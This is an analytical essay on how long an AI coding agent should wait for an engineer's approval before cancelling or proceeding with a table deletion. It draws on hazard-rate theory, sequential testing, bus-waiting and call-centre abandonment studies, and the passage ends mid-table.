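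This is a simple case of the *sequential probability ratio test*, from Wald's *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945). The test is used to decide between two hypotheses, here that the table is in use and that it is not. After each observation, the statistician calculates how many times more likely it is under the first hypothesis than under the second, and multiplies a running product by this ratio. She accepts the first hypothesis if the product reaches an upper boundary, accepts the second if it reaches a lower boundary, and otherwise takes another observation. If she wants to be wrong at most about 5 percent of the time under either hypothesis, the boundaries are roughly 19 and 1/19.

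Wald's *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action* (1945) lets the investigator choose the two error risks. The waiting agent can instead derive its boundaries from the losses, which are 1,000 for a wrong deletion, 60 for a needless cancellation and 1 for each further minute. It deletes the table at one boundary and cancels at the other.

Expecting to learn something useful while waiting can widen the range of p in which the agent should hold, but can't narrow it. The agent could always ignore the evidence and wait for the engineer, so the evidence can't increase the expected loss from the best holding plan. The expected losses from proceeding or falling back immediately stay the same.

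The effect can be large. Suppose the agent can check one log, which takes five minutes and has no downside except the delay. At p = 0.55, an agent without the log should cancel, because the expected loss from holding would be 30 + 0.55 × 60 = 63. With the log, that loss falls to about 56, because if the log shows a query, the agent can cancel after five minutes instead of waiting another half hour, on average, for the engineer to say no. The upper cutoff rises from 50 to 63 percent. The lower one falls from 3.2 to about 0.85 percent, because a check that catches half of the wrong deletions is worth a five-minute delay. At the lower end, though, the agent is holding to check the log, not to hear from the engineer.

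Evidence can also run out. In the model from Wang and colleagues, a search of the records either answers the agent's question completely or fails, and each failure makes it less likely that the records contain the answer. While the person is unavailable, the agent should keep searching as long as

chance of success × (cost of the person's time + cost of the remaining wait) > cost of a search

In one example, the first search has a 30 percent chance of success. The agent should stop searching after five failures, when the chance has dropped to about 2 percent, and wait.

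### Testing a reward that may disappear

A recent paper combines learning with a random time limit. Campbell, Gaitsgori and colleagues (2026), in *Grab It Before It's Gone*, consider a reward R that has one of two known values, one positive and one negative. An observer can't see R directly, but watches a noisy signal

X(t) = Rt + W(t)

where W is Brownian motion, a continuous random walk. The signal drifts upward if the reward is good and downward if it is bad. The observer can claim the reward at any moment until it disappears, which happens at a random time that may depend on R. For instance, a company interviewing a job applicant learns more from each interview, but the applicant may accept another offer first, and a strong applicant will probably get one sooner.

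The best policy is to update the probability that the reward is good and to claim the reward as soon as that probability reaches a boundary, b(t), which can change over time. Campbell and colleagues prove that the boundary satisfies an integral equation, and they compute it for six examples by backward induction. In three of these, where the chance that the reward is still available decays exponentially, the boundary rises for most of the period and then drops steeply near the end, when little time is left to learn. With a different pattern of decay, the boundary falls throughout.

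There is a simpler solution if the disappearance time is memoryless and there is no final date. Ekström and Wang (2022), in *Stopping problems with an unknown state*, show that the boundary is then constant, provided the signal is equally informative throughout. The odds that the reward is good must reach

break-even odds × γ/(γ − 1)

where γ is a number above 1 that grows as the reward becomes more likely to vanish soon. Suppose the coding agent can delete the table only while a maintenance window is open, and the window closes at random. Without further learning, it would delete at p = 6 percent. Measure time so that one unit of observation changes the logarithm of the odds by a half on average. If the window stays open for one unit on average, whether or not the table is in use, γ is 2 and the agent should wait until p has fallen to 3.1 percent. If the window stays open for a third as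 long, γ is 3 and the agent should settle for 4.1 percent.

These results carry over only partly to an agent waiting for help. In the reward problem, the only drawback of waiting is that the reward may vanish. Rejecting it early therefore gains nothing, and there is no second boundary. The waiting agent loses something every minute, so it also needs a boundary for cancelling. When its random time arrives, it gets an answer instead of losing its chance. Campbell and colleagues leave payoffs after the random time to future work, although they expect many of their techniques to apply.

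In a closer example from Ekström and Wang's paper, the observer minimises the chance of a wrong decision plus a penalty per unit of time, and can learn the truth at a random time, but only in one of the two states. Ekström and Wang expect two boundaries, as in Wald's test. Similarly, if an engineer replies to object but never to approve, her silence is evidence in favour of the deletion. If she takes 30 minutes on average to object, p falls from 20 percent to 8.4 percent after half an hour of silence and to 3.3 percent after an hour. Changes like this can move a deadline during the wait. If an engineer takes equally long to say yes or no, silence doesn't change p.

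### Rare and severe harms

The main objection to all of these cutoffs is that nobody knows p and L well enough to use them, especially when the harm is rare and severe. Medicine has faced this problem for decades without solving it. According to Djulbegovic and colleagues, doctors have rarely used the threshold model because its thresholds look implausibly far from the ones they apply in practice. For tuberculosis, de Rooij and colleagues report calculated treatment thresholds of around 2 to 3 percent, while most doctors said they would not treat a patient whose probability of disease was below 20 to 50 percent.

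The probabilities of rare events, such as deaths from treatment, are hard to estimate, which may partly explain why doctors' thresholds differed from the calculated ones. But this can't be the whole explanation, because thresholds calculated from the doctors' own estimates were about as low as those calculated from published figures. Doctors also seemed to give more weight to harm they cause by treating than to harm they allow by not treating. In one Rwandan study, including cost and regret raised the calculated threshold from 2.8 to 11.9 percent. So the disagreement is partly about how bad each outcome is. The designer of a coding agent has to settle the same question when choosing L, for example whether a deletion by the agent should count as worse than an equally expensive delay.

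To see how much an error in L matters, suppose that a wrong deletion would cause a loss of 10,000 instead of 1,000, and that the average reply time is still 30 minutes.

| L | Engineer's answers | Proceed below | Fall back above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | always right | 3.2% | 50% |
| 1,000 | miss 5% of wrong deletions | 3.4% | 28% |
| 10,000 | always right | 0.30% | 50% |
| 10,000 | miss 5% of wrong deletions | 0.32% | 5.4% |

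The lower cutoff falls by a factor of ten. The upper one doesn't move if the answers are always right, because an agent near it will never delete a table that is in use, however bad that would be. With fallible answers, the upper cutoff falls from 28 to 5.4 percent. At p = 0.2, the agent should then cancel even if the engineer says yes, since a 1.2 percent chance of losing 10,000 is worse than a certain loss of 60.

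The objection is therefore strongest against proceeding without an answer. To show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 0.3 percent of such deletions are wrong, a company would need a record of about 1,000 similar deletions with no mistakes. For 3.2 percent, it would need a little over 90. An agent without such a record has a weak case for proceeding, so its real choice is between holding and falling back. If the engineer is very reliable, the agent can choose without a precise estimate, by judging whether the deletion is more likely wrong than right. If she isn't, it also needs to know L and her error rate.

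An agent that is uncertain about p can use the average of the possible values, weighted by likelihood, because expected costs depend only on that average. If it thinks p is probably 1 percent but sees a one-in-ten chance that it has misunderstood the situation and p is 30 percent, it should use 3.9 percent. It should then hold, although it would have proceeded if it had used only its best guess.

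L can also vary. *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* lets the probability of disease and the benefit and harm of treatment differ between patients. If the most important tables are also most likely to be in use, multiplying the average p by the average L underestimates the expected loss from proceeding. Suppose half of the tables have p = 1 percent and L = 100, and the other half have p = 5 percent and L = 1,900. Multiplying the averages, 3 percent and 1,000, gives an expected loss of 30, but the true figure is 48.

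## When is it best to fall back at once or to wait indefinitely?

In the memoryless examples, a half-hour deadline never had the lowest expected cost when compared with cancelling the clean-up at once and waiting all day for the engineer. Mandelbaum and Shimkin proved a much more general result. If c, A and K are constant and the hazard rate never falls, no deadline between zero and infinity beats both extremes, so the agent should either stop at once or hold until the answer comes.

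### Why compromises lose

The proof starts from the marginal rule. With constant costs, J rises while hG is below c and falls while hG is above c.

If the hazard rate never falls, then hG never falls either, because G is constant. So once another minute of waiting is worthwhile, every later minute is too. The slope of J can therefore change sign only once, from positive to negative, so J either falls throughout, rises throughout, or rises to a peak and then falls.

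If J keeps falling as the deadline moves later, the agent should hold until the answer comes, and if J keeps rising, it should stop at once. If J rises to a peak and then falls, a deadline before the peak is worse than stopping at once, because J has been rising since the start. A deadline after the peak is worse than holding for the answer, because J is still falling. In each of these cases, the better of stopping at once and holding for the answer is at least as good as any deadline in between.

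All deadlines tie when the hazard rate is constant at exactly c/G. In the database example, that rate is 1/48 per minute, and J is 60 for every deadline.

This is the reverse of the monotone case from Chow and Robbins, where the look-ahead rule is safe. Here, waiting can be unprofitable at first and profitable later, which the look-ahead rule does not account for. Only a constant hazard rate with constant costs fits both cases.

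The proof still holds if the costs vary a little, because it only needs the slope to change sign once, from positive to negative. In the example of the clean-up that gets harder to cancel, waiting longer worsens the expected outcome for the first five and a half minutes and improves it after that, so the agent again has to choose between cancelling at once and holding for the answer.

If the hazard rate is ever positive and never falls afterwards, a reply is certain to come eventually. Because of this condition, the theorem doesn't cover an agent that suspects the engineer has left the company and will never reply.

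### Only the average reply time matters

To choose between falling back at once and waiting indefinitely, the agent compares K, the cost of stopping at once, with the cost of holding until the answer comes, which is A plus c times the average reply time. Holding is better when the average reply time is below the break-even wait, G/c, which is 48 minutes in the example. If replies are memoryless, this test is equivalent to checking whether hG exceeds c. If the hazard rate rises over time, the two tests can disagree, and the one based on the average reply time is correct.

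Nothing else about the reply time matters. An engineer who always takes 40 minutes and one who takes anything from 0 to 80 minutes both lead to an expected cost of 52. In the experiments in *Chasing Tails* (2026), however, greater variance made a wait less attractive to people, and the shape of the distribution also mattered. If the colleagues who depend on the clean-up feel the same, a constant c understates how much an unpredictable wait burdens them.

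When the hazard rate never falls, the expected remaining wait never grows, so an agent that was right to start holding never has a reason to stop. But an agent that should have cancelled at the start may later be right to hold.

### An engineer who checks her messages at intervals

Suppose the engineer reads her messages every two hours and answers immediately, but the agent doesn't know when she last looked. The reply is equally likely to come at any time in the 120 minutes after the agent asks. After t minutes without a reply, the hazard rate is 1/(120 − t), which rises as the next check gets closer. The table gives the expected cost of several deadlines for four intervals between checks.

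| Deadline | Every 40 minutes | Every 80 minutes | Every 96 minutes | Every 120 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 10 minutes | 56.8 | 63.4 | 64.5 | 65.6 |
| 30 minutes | 42.8 | 66.4 | 70.3 | 74.3 |
| 60 minutes | 32 | 61.5 | 71.3 | 81 |
| never | 32 | 52 | 60 | 72 |

With the two-hour interval, the average wait is 60 minutes, which is longer than 48, so the agent should cancel at once. Waiting for the answer costs 72. Giving up after 30 minutes costs even more, about 74, because the answer arrives by then in only a quarter of cases. Otherwise, the agent has lost 30 to the delay and still has to cancel.

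Suppose the agent mistakenly holds for that half hour. The remaining wait is now equally likely to be anything from 0 to 90 minutes, so it averages 45 minutes. Holding from here on costs 57, while cancelling still costs 60, so the agent should keep holding, even though it should not have started. Holding becomes the better choice after 24 minutes, when the average remaining wait drops below 48 minutes.

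When the engineer checks every 80 minutes, holding costs 52 and cancelling costs 60, so holding is better. But the agent would cancel under the look-ahead rule, because hG starts at 48/80, or 0.6, which is less than the delay cost of 1. Waiting loses money until minute 32, but the later minutes more than make up for it. The agent can see this only by comparing the cost of the whole wait with the cost of cancelling. The look-ahead rule gives the wrong answer for any interval between 48 and 96 minutes.

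### Walking or waiting for the bus

*Walk versus Wait* (Chen, Kominers and Sinnott, 2008) poses the same problem at a bus stop. Justin, one of the three mathematicians, wants the shortest average journey to a friend's house. He can walk, wait for a bus that comes at an unpredictable time, or wait for a while and then walk. If walking takes 60 minutes and the bus ride takes 12, the numbers match those in the clean-up. Walking is the fallback, the ride is the time still needed after an answer, and a bus that comes at once saves 48 minutes. The table above then gives Justin's average journey times for buses that run every 40, 80, 96 or 120 minutes.

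Chen and colleagues defined the optimal waiting time as the deadline at which the expected journey takes as long as walking. For evenly spread arrivals, after correcting a sign in the printed solution, it is twice the difference between the bus interval and the time the bus saves. If a bus comes every 80 minutes and saves 48, the deadline is 2 × (80 − 48) = 64 minutes. But this is only a break-even point, because a traveller who gives up after 64 minutes averages 60 minutes, the same as walking from the start. The best plan is to stay until the bus comes, which takes 52 minutes on average.

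In *A Note on Walking Versus Waiting*, Morton (2008) minimised the journey time instead and used the hazard rate, which he calls the appearance rate, to reach the all-or-nothing result. He gives simple conditions for a bus with a known interval and an unknown timetable.

- If the interval is shorter than the time the bus saves, wait. Every extra minute of patience shortens the expected journey.
- If the interval is between one and two times the time saved, wait, and don't give up. The worst moment to leave is the interval minus the time saved.
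- If the interval is more than twice the time saved, walk at once.

With 48 minutes saved, the thresholds are 48 and 96 minutes. At 96 minutes, waiting indefinitely and walking at once both take an hour on average, but waiting for 48 minutes and then walking takes an average of 72 minutes.

Chen and colleagues also considered stops further along the route. They concluded that walking to a later stop and waiting there never helps, so the laziest strategy is best. *A Note on Walk versus Wait* (2008) corrected a detail of this argument by shifting the arrival times at the second stop, because part of the wait is over by the time Justin has walked there. Morton accepts that it is pointless to walk to a later stop and then wait indefinitely, since the bus may overtake Justin between stops. The argument leaves out the option to keep walking and board the bus if it comes by when he is near a stop.

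Walking while watching for the bus is better than just walking if Justin has any chance of catching the bus that way, and it can also be better than waiting. With a bus every 80 minutes, the average journey when he walks and watches is 60 minutes minus 14.4 times the chance of catching a bus that comes past. Waiting at the first stop averages 52 minutes, so he should set off if that chance is above about 56 percent. When the interval between buses is shorter than the time the bus saves, waiting at the first stop is best even if he would catch every bus that passed him.

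An agent can be in Justin's position if its fallback takes time and an answer would still be useful partway through. A driverless car that has turned onto a detour can rejoin its route if the operator replies before the next junction. The coding agent might start reworking the release so that it no longer depends on the clean-up, and drop that work if the engineer says yes. Falling back then doesn't quite end the wait, and K is larger than the actual loss from falling back. It seems sensible for such an agent to leave its question open after it starts to fall back, unless an open question burdens the engineer.

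### Leaving the decision with the person

Under a rule from Scerri and colleagues, an agent should leave a decision with the person if replies are memoryless and delay costs don't accelerate. This rule is a special case of the same result, and it holds for any agent that was right to hand the decision over, however high the total delay cost might become.

Only the expected further cost matters. If the engineer whose memoryless replies average 30 minutes has been silent for three hours, the agent has already lost 180, three times the cost of cancelling, and can't recover it by cancelling now. The expected further wait is still 30 minutes, so holding costs 42 from here on and cancelling costs 60. Such a long silence would happen only about once in 400 requests, so in practice it would probably suggest that the replies aren't memoryless rather than that the agent has been unlucky.

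Scerri and colleagues didn't follow this rule in their system, because delay costs there accelerated. A few minutes' delay to a meeting is a nuisance, but the harm grows quickly when a room full of people is waiting for someone who may not come. They estimated that users took five minutes on average to answer at a workstation, an hour on a handheld device, and two days to decide whether to give a talk. With exponentially rising delay costs, handing over a decision for good had a very low expected utility for every combination of user location and meeting importance they considered. The case for indefinite waiting therefore depends heavily on c staying constant, even when reply times are memoryless.

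### Other reasons to hold or fall back

Several other conditions seem to favour either falling back at once or waiting indefinitely. The marginal rule, which compares hG with c, shows to what extent each condition does so. Reply times in the table are memoryless, except in the last row, where no reply comes.

| Situation | Average reply time | Gain per minute, hG | Loss per minute, c | Better extreme |
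|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database example | 60 minutes | 0.8 | 1 | fall back |
| No delay cost | 60 minutes | 0.8 | 0 | hold |
| Delay cost ends after 30 minutes | 60 minutes | 0.8 | 1, then 0 | hold |
| B = 600 and L = 10,000 | 60 minutes | 8 | 1 | hold |
| Database example | 30 minutes | 1.6 | 1 | hold |
| B = 5 | 30 minutes | 0.13 | 1 | fall back |
| p = 0.95 | 30 minutes | 0.1 | 1 | fall back |
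| Nobody will answer | none | 0 | 1 | fall back |

If the delay cost c is zero, waiting is worthwhile as long as there is any chance of a useful answer, even if the hazard rate falls. But a delay cost of zero is hard to reconcile with a cancellation cost of 60. An agent that waits forever never finishes the clean-up, which is about as bad as cancelling it, so a designer who sets c to zero has probably left out some of the harm of delay.

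Delay costs more plausibly stop at some point, as they do in the model from Scerri and colleagues. Suppose the clean-up was meant for a release that leaves in 30 minutes. Further delay after that adds no cost, but cancelling still costs 60 because someone has to set the job up again. The 60-minute engineer was too slow to be worth waiting for when the delay cost never stopped. Now the expected delay cost is only 23.6, so holding until she answers costs 35.6 in total. Planning to give up at the 30-minute mark would cost 64.7, because an agent still waiting then would add the cancellation cost just as waiting stopped adding any. Once the release has gone, the agent can hold even for a reply that may never come, since waiting longer adds no cost.

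Holding is also attractive when both alternatives are very bad. If cancelling costs 600 and a wrong deletion costs 10,000, an answer is worth 480, and the break-even wait rises from 48 minutes to eight hours. The agent should still cancel if the engineer takes two days on average to answer. When it is dangerous to stop, it is often also dangerous to stand still while waiting. For a driverless car with nowhere safe to pull over, c may be so high that the break-even wait is a few seconds.

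A fallback with a small loss has the opposite effect, however dangerous the action is. Whenever the agent would otherwise fall back, G equals (1 − p)B, so it can't be more than B. Suppose the coding agent could leave the table in place and add it to a list for next month's review, at a loss of 5. An answer would then be worth 4, which is far too little to justify waiting 30 minutes for an engineer. If a designer reduces the loss from falling back, the agent therefore loses less when it falls back and also has less reason to wait.

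An answer is likewise worth little when the verdict is nearly certain, but the best action may then be to proceed rather than fall back. At p = 1 percent, the expected loss from deleting the table is 10, compared with a loss of 60 from cancelling, so the agent should stop waiting and proceed.

Finally, there may be nobody to answer. Chen and colleagues end their paper with Justin sitting at the bus stop on a public holiday, when no buses are running. Under the marginal rule, the agent should cancel at once in this case, since hG is zero and every minute is a loss, but it usually doesn't know that no reply is coming. Suppose there is some chance that the 30-minute engineer is at work and otherwise no reply will ever come. hG starts at 1.6 times that chance and falls as the silence goes on. If the chance is below 62.5 percent, hG is below 1 from the start, so the agent should cancel at once.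 Above 62.5 percent, a limited wait is better than either canceling at once or waiting indefinitely, because hG starts above 1 and eventually falls below it.

### Callers who hang up partway

Telephone callers don't behave as the theorem implies. Mandelbaum and Shimkin cite AT&T figures in which 44 percent of callers gave up when an operator took 15 seconds to respond, and 69 percent when the operator took 30. About a quarter of callers were apparently willing to wait for 15 seconds but not for 30. Yet in the standard model of a call centre, where calls arrive at random and several operators take them in order, the hazard rate never falls, even when some callers hang up. Rational callers with constant costs would therefore either leave as soon as they found out that they had to wait, or stay to the end. Mandelbaum and Shimkin found this an unsatisfactory description of real callers and named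 three assumptions that could be at fault: the constant delay cost, the model of the queue, and callers' knowledge of how long waits usually are.

Zohar, Mandelbaum and Shimkin (2002), in *Adaptive Behavior of Impatient Customers in Tele-Queues*, used records of every call to a bank's call centre in 1999. For each 15-minute period of the day, they compared the average wait with the share of waiting callers who hung up. Among novices, such as potential customers asking about an offer, that share rose by about 12.5 percentage points when the average wait went from 80 to 120 seconds, and by the same amount again from 120 to 160.

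By contrast, about 38 percent of experienced callers, who were ringing for technical help with internet banking, hung up whether the average wait was 100 seconds or 240. For that share to stay steady, they must have been more patient at the times of day when waits were longer. Zohar and colleagues estimated that their patience grew by slightly more than one second for each extra second of expected wait.

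The callers' behavior fits the all-or-nothing rule poorly in two ways. They left partway through the wait, and they were more patient when the average wait was longer. With constant costs, a longer average wait makes holding less worthwhile, so more callers should have left immediately. Some of the pattern may reflect differences in who calls at different times, since the 240-second average comes from just before midnight, when people may have more time to spare. But the researchers also grouped the novices' calls by time of day, and the novices did not show the same patience.

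The shape of the hazard rate probably doesn't explain why people hang up partway through a wait. Zohar and colleagues found that the waits of callers who got through were very close to memoryless, but this evidence omits everyone who hung up. Mandelbaum and Zeltyn (2013), in *Data-Stories about (Im)Patient Customers in Tele-Queues*, corrected for this in data from a small Israeli call centre by estimating how long each caller would have had to wait if she had stayed. The hazard rate of reaching an operator was fairly stable after the first few seconds, yet people hung up throughout the wait, with two peaks just after recorded announcements.

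That leaves the delay cost and the callers' beliefs. Shimkin and Mandelbaum (2004), in *Rational Abandonment from Tele-Queues*, showed that hanging up partway through a wait can be rational when the cost of waiting grows faster than in proportion to time. Zohar and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that stress increases once a wait exceeds what the caller expected. If so, the delay cost is low at first and rises after the expected time has passed, which would explain both the partway hang-ups and the extra patience at busy times. The evidence therefore counts most directly against a constant c, although mistaken beliefs could produce some of the same behaviour.

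Shimkin and Mandelbaum also studied *myopic* callers, who leave as soon as waiting a little longer stops looking worthwhile, much like an agent using the look-ahead rule. With constant costs and a hazard rate that never falls, a myopic caller still leaves immediately or never. Short-sightedness may make her choose the wrong one of these two options, but it doesn't explain why a caller would leave after waiting a while.

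People seem to respond to the pattern of delays when they can learn it. In the laboratory study *High monetary reward rates and caloric rewards decrease temporal persistence*, participants were about three times as likely to quit at any given moment when delays were long-tailed as when they were uniform. This is the direction expected from the hazard rates, since uniform delays favor persistence. However, the study attributes the difference to the higher reward rate in the long-tailed setting, so it is not a clean test of the theorem.

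An AI agent doesn't get irritated on hold, so c doesn't rise for that reason, though it may if the people waiting for the agent's work get irritated. Mistaken beliefs about reply times are more of a concern, because the choice between falling back at once and waiting indefinitely depends on the average reply time, and an agent that gives up early never sees the late replies.

Zohar and colleagues ran into this problem when they simulated callers who learned the average wait from their own calls and hung up after 80 percent of it. One group of callers divided their total time on hold by the number of calls that got through, a formula that is correct only for memoryless waits. These callers estimated the average wait at about 1.65 units of time, while the paper's equation gives about 1.4.

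The same formula could lead the coding agent to choose the wrong extreme. Suppose the engineer checks her messages every 80 minutes and the agent has always used a 30-minute deadline. The agent has waited an average of 24.4 minutes per request and received answers to 37.5 percent of its requests, so the formula gives an average reply time of 65 minutes, although the true average is 40. The agent would decide that she is too slow and cancel at once, at a cost of 60, when holding would cost 52.

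A second group of simulated callers used the Kaplan–Meier estimator, a standard method for data in which some waits are cut short. It estimates the hazard rate separately at each moment from the waits still in progress, and these callers' estimates were close to the theoretical value. But no method can estimate what happens after a deadline if the agent never waits past it. In both simulations, each caller waited until someone answered on one call in thirty, and Zohar and colleagues found that this was important for the estimates to stabilize. The coding agent can learn more easily, because the engineer may well answer its message after it has cancelled, and it only needs to record when she does.

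## When is it best to wait for a limited time and then stop?

A limited wait is best when holding is worthwhile at first but not later. Holding for another minute is worthwhile while hG is above c, so hG must fall below c during the wait. This can happen because the hazard rate falls, the answer loses value, or delay becomes more harmful. Mandelbaum and Shimkin prove that if only the hazard rate changes, and it starts above c/G and never rises, the best deadline is the moment it drops to c/G. In the database example, c/G is 1/48, or about 2.1 percent, per minute.

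### Long-tailed replies

A convenient curve for long-tailed replies is

S(t) = (1 + t/s)^(−a)

which statisticians call a Lomax or Pareto type II distribution. The scale s is a number of minutes, and a larger a makes very late replies rarer. The hazard rate is

h(t) = a/(s + t)

Setting hG equal to c and solving for the time gives the deadline

T = aG/c − s

If the result is negative, the agent should stop at once.

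Suppose a = 1.5 and s = 20. The average reply time, s/(a − 1), is 40 minutes. The hazard rate starts at 7.5 percent per minute and falls to 2.1 percent after 1.5 × 48 − 20 = 52 minutes, so that is the best deadline. The table gives the expected cost of several deadlines for this engineer and for one whose reply times are memoryless with the same average.

| Deadline | Long-tailed replies | Memoryless replies |
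|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 60 |
| 10 minutes | 45.5 | 58.2 |
| 30 minutes | 38.8 | 55.8 |
| 52 minutes | 37.9 | 54.2 |
| 2 hours | 39.5 | 52.4 |
| 8 hours | 44.4 | 52.0 |
| never | 52 | 52 |

Waiting indefinitely costs 52 with either engineer, because the cost depends only on the average reply time. With a deadline, the long-tailed engineer is much better to wait for. Half of her replies come within 12 minutes, compared with 28 minutes for the memoryless engineer, and her average is 40 minutes only because a few replies take many hours. About 85 percent of her replies arrive within the 52-minute deadline, and stopping then cuts the average delay from 40 minutes to 19. If she hasn't replied by then, the average remaining wait is 144 minutes. For the memoryless engineer it is still 40 minutes, so giving up on her at that point saves nothing.

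Any deadline from 30 minutes to two hours has an expected cost at most 4 percent above the minimum. Stopping much too early is a worse mistake, and a designer could easily make it by basing the deadline on the average remaining wait instead of the hazard rate. For the engineer with long-tailed wait times, the average remaining wait passes the break-even wait of 48 minutes after only four minutes. An agent that stopped then would have an expected cost of 52, the same as if it never stopped. At that point, the benefit of holding for another minute is still three times the cost, and the agent can hold for that minute without committing to the whole wait.

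For the same reason, a limited wait can be worthwhile even if late replies are so common that the average reply time is infinite. With a = 1 and s = 20, which give an infinite average, the best deadline is 28 minutes and the expected cost is 49.5, well below 60.

The Yahoo Mail users measured by Kooti and colleagues took a median of 47 minutes and a mean of 1,157 minutes to reply, which a curve with a = 1.04 and s = 50 roughly reproduces. If the engineer replied like them, the best deadline in the database example would be almost exactly zero, because the first minute of holding would gain about as much as it lost. If cancelling instead cost 600 and a wrong deletion 10,000, an answer would be worth 480 and the best deadline would be about seven and a half hours. The expected cost would then be 273, compared with 600 for cancelling at once and 1,277 for waiting indefinitely. These figures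 are a little optimistic because the data leave out messages that never got a reply.

Hazard rates also fall when an agent's requests reach people in different situations, even if each person's replies are memoryless. Choi and Joshi (2026), in *Adaptive KV Retention for LLM Agents at Human-Approval Timescales*, study a related decision for the server running an agent. While the agent waits for approval, the server can keep the model's stored work on the conversation so far, which takes up memory, or discard it and recompute it later. They point out that a time limit on storage is useless if waits are memoryless. If waits are a mixture of short and long, a limit helps separate the requests that will resume soon from those that won't. In their simulations, which used synthetic waits, a time limit beat keeping everything once more than about 39 percent of waits were shorter than a break-even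 time that depends on the hardware.

One of their mixtures has equal numbers of short waits, averaging one minute, and long waits, averaging 59 minutes. If both kinds are memoryless and the coding agent faces this mixture, its best deadline is 5.6 minutes, at an expected cost of 37.1. The overall average wait is 30 minutes, the same as for the memoryless engineer for whom the agent should hold as long as it takes, so holding that long would again cost 42. But after six minutes of silence, the engineer is almost certainly in the slow group, and a further wait averaging 59 minutes is too long.

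An agent that holds for a while and then cancels can be consistent, even though it could have cancelled at the start. Its preferences don't change during the wait, but it learns from the silence that the answer is probably further away than it first expected. *Rational Temporal Predictions Can Underlie Apparent Failures to Delay Gratification* shows how people with stable preferences and accurate beliefs can similarly give up on a long-run goal for a short-run alternative that was available all along, when the timing of the outcome is uncertain.

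### Requests that never get an answer

Suppose 90 percent of requests get an answer, with memoryless replies that average ten minutes, and the other 10 percent never do. Let q be the share that get an answer and m their average reply time. The chance of silence up to time t is

S(t) = q e^(−t/m) + (1 − q)

The first term shrinks as time passes and the second doesn't, so a long silence increasingly points to a request that nobody will answer. The hazard rate is

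h(t) = (1/m) × q e^(−t/m) / S(t)

The fraction q e^(−t/m)/S(t) is the chance that an answer is still coming, given the silence so far. It starts at 90 percent. Setting hG equal to c shows that the agent should stop when this chance has fallen to cm/G, which is 10/48, or 21 percent. Solving for the time gives

T = m × ln[ q/(1 − q) × (G/(cm) − 1) ]

For this engineer, that is 10 × ln(9 × 3.8), or about 35 minutes. The expected cost is 30.3, compared with 22 if every request got an answer.

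| Share never answered | Best deadline | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 82 minutes | 22.1 |
| 1% | 59 minutes | 23.1 |
| 10% | 35 minutes | 30.3 |
| 50% | 13 minutes | 52.7 |
| 80% | 0 | 60 |

When unanswered requests are rare, making them ten times rarer adds only about 23 minutes to the deadline, so a rough estimate of their share is good enough. Ignoring the possibility of no answer is a serious error, because waiting indefinitely has an infinite expected cost if any requests go unanswered. A very long timeout is bad too. If 10 percent of requests go unanswered, a 24-hour timeout has an expected cost of about 170, nearly three times the cost of cancelling at once.

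Mandelbaum and Shimkin introduced this possibility to explain why telephone callers hang up partway through a wait. In their extended model, each caller has some chance of entering a *fault state*, where no operator will ever pick up, and she can't tell when this has happened. The model covers both a system that forgets a single caller and one that sometimes fails for everybody, because a caller who hears only silence can't distinguish between them. For the coding agent, the corresponding cases would be a message that the engineer overlooked and a broken notification service.

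The Swedish engineer Conny Palm studied a real example of the fault state. Telephone users around Stockholm often heard no ringing tone because of dialling errors, and so faced an endless wait. Mandelbaum and Shimkin also use the fault state to represent other causes of unusual congestion, such as a change in the number of operators.

### When the hazard rate rises before it falls

Mandelbaum and Shimkin show that, even with a fault state, the hazard rate in their call centre can rise at first, as the caller gets closer to the usual time of service, and then fall as she begins to suspect a fault. They consider this the simplest realistic pattern for a caller's beliefs. If the rate only rose, she would grow more hopeful the longer she was ignored, and if it only fell, there would be no typical waiting time.

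With this pattern, the hazard rate may cross c/G twice, first on the way up and then on the way down. Stopping at the first crossing is worse than stopping slightly earlier or later, so the best deadline is either zero or the second crossing. The agent has to compare the expected costs of these two deadlines.

Suppose the engineer who reads her messages every 80 minutes may have missed this one, in which case she will never answer. The hazard rate rises until minute 80, by which time she must have checked, and then drops to zero. The agent should therefore either cancel at once or hold for 80 minutes and then cancel. If the chance of a missed message is 5 percent, the 80-minute deadline is better, with an expected cost of 56.4. At 10 percent its expected cost is 60.8, so cancelling at once is better. The best deadline jumps from 80 minutes to zero when the chance passes about 9 percent.

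Mandelbaum and Shimkin find a similar jump when they vary the cost–benefit ratio c/G. For callers whose hazard rate rises and then steadily falls, the best time to hang up changes smoothly with the ratio, except for at most one jump between zero and some positive time. Near such a jump, hanging up at once and waiting until that positive time are almost equally good, so an error in estimating the chance of a missed message does little harm even though it switches the agent from one plan to the other.

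### An unknown reply rate

An agent can also need a deadline because it doesn't know the engineer well. Suppose her replies are memoryless, with a constant rate of λ per minute, but this is the agent's first request to her and it has only a vague idea of λ. A *gamma distribution* is a flexible way to describe such a belief. It gives each possible rate a weight proportional to

λ^(a−1) e^(−sλ)

The average rate under this belief is *a*/*s*. The agent is roughly as sure of the rate as if it had already seen *a* replies in *s* minutes of waiting.

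If the rate is λ, the chance of silence for t minutes is e^(−λt). By Bayes' rule, t minutes of silence multiply the weight on each rate λ by e^(−λt), which turns the factor e^(−sλ) into e^(−(s+t)λ). The belief is still a gamma distribution with the same a, but s increases to s + t. The average rate falls to a/(s + t), which is the hazard rate of the long-tailed curve. Averaging e^(−λt) over the initial belief gives the curve itself, (1 + t/s)^(−a).

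So an agent whose belief has a = 1.5 and s = 20 should stop after 52 minutes, as it would if the replies were in fact long-tailed. It would hold indefinitely if it knew the rate was 1/30 and cancel at once if it knew the rate was 1/60. It doesn't know the rate, but 52 minutes of silence is enough evidence that she is too slow.

The case a = 1 also appears in the study of impatience. *Hyperbolic discounting* (Said, 2018) describes a proposal by Sozou (1998) about people who may lose a promised reward while they wait for it. If the risk of loss were constant and known, the reward's present value would fall exponentially with the delay. Sozou instead assumed that people are unsure of the risk and that their belief about it follows an exponential distribution, which is a gamma distribution with a = 1. The present value is then proportional to 1/(1 + t/s), the "hyperbolic" pattern that economists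 had often treated as irrational. In Sozou's case the random event is the loss of the reward, whereas the engineer's answer is itself the reward, but the averaging over unknown rates is the same.

A deadline that comes from ignorance disappears as the agent gains experience. Every reply adds 1 to a, and every minute of waiting adds 1 to s, even if the agent gave up on the request. The next table starts from a = 1.5 and s = 20 and assumes that the engineer's replies so far have taken an average of exactly 30 or 60 minutes.

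| Replies seen so far | Deadline if they averaged 30 minutes | Deadline if they averaged 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|
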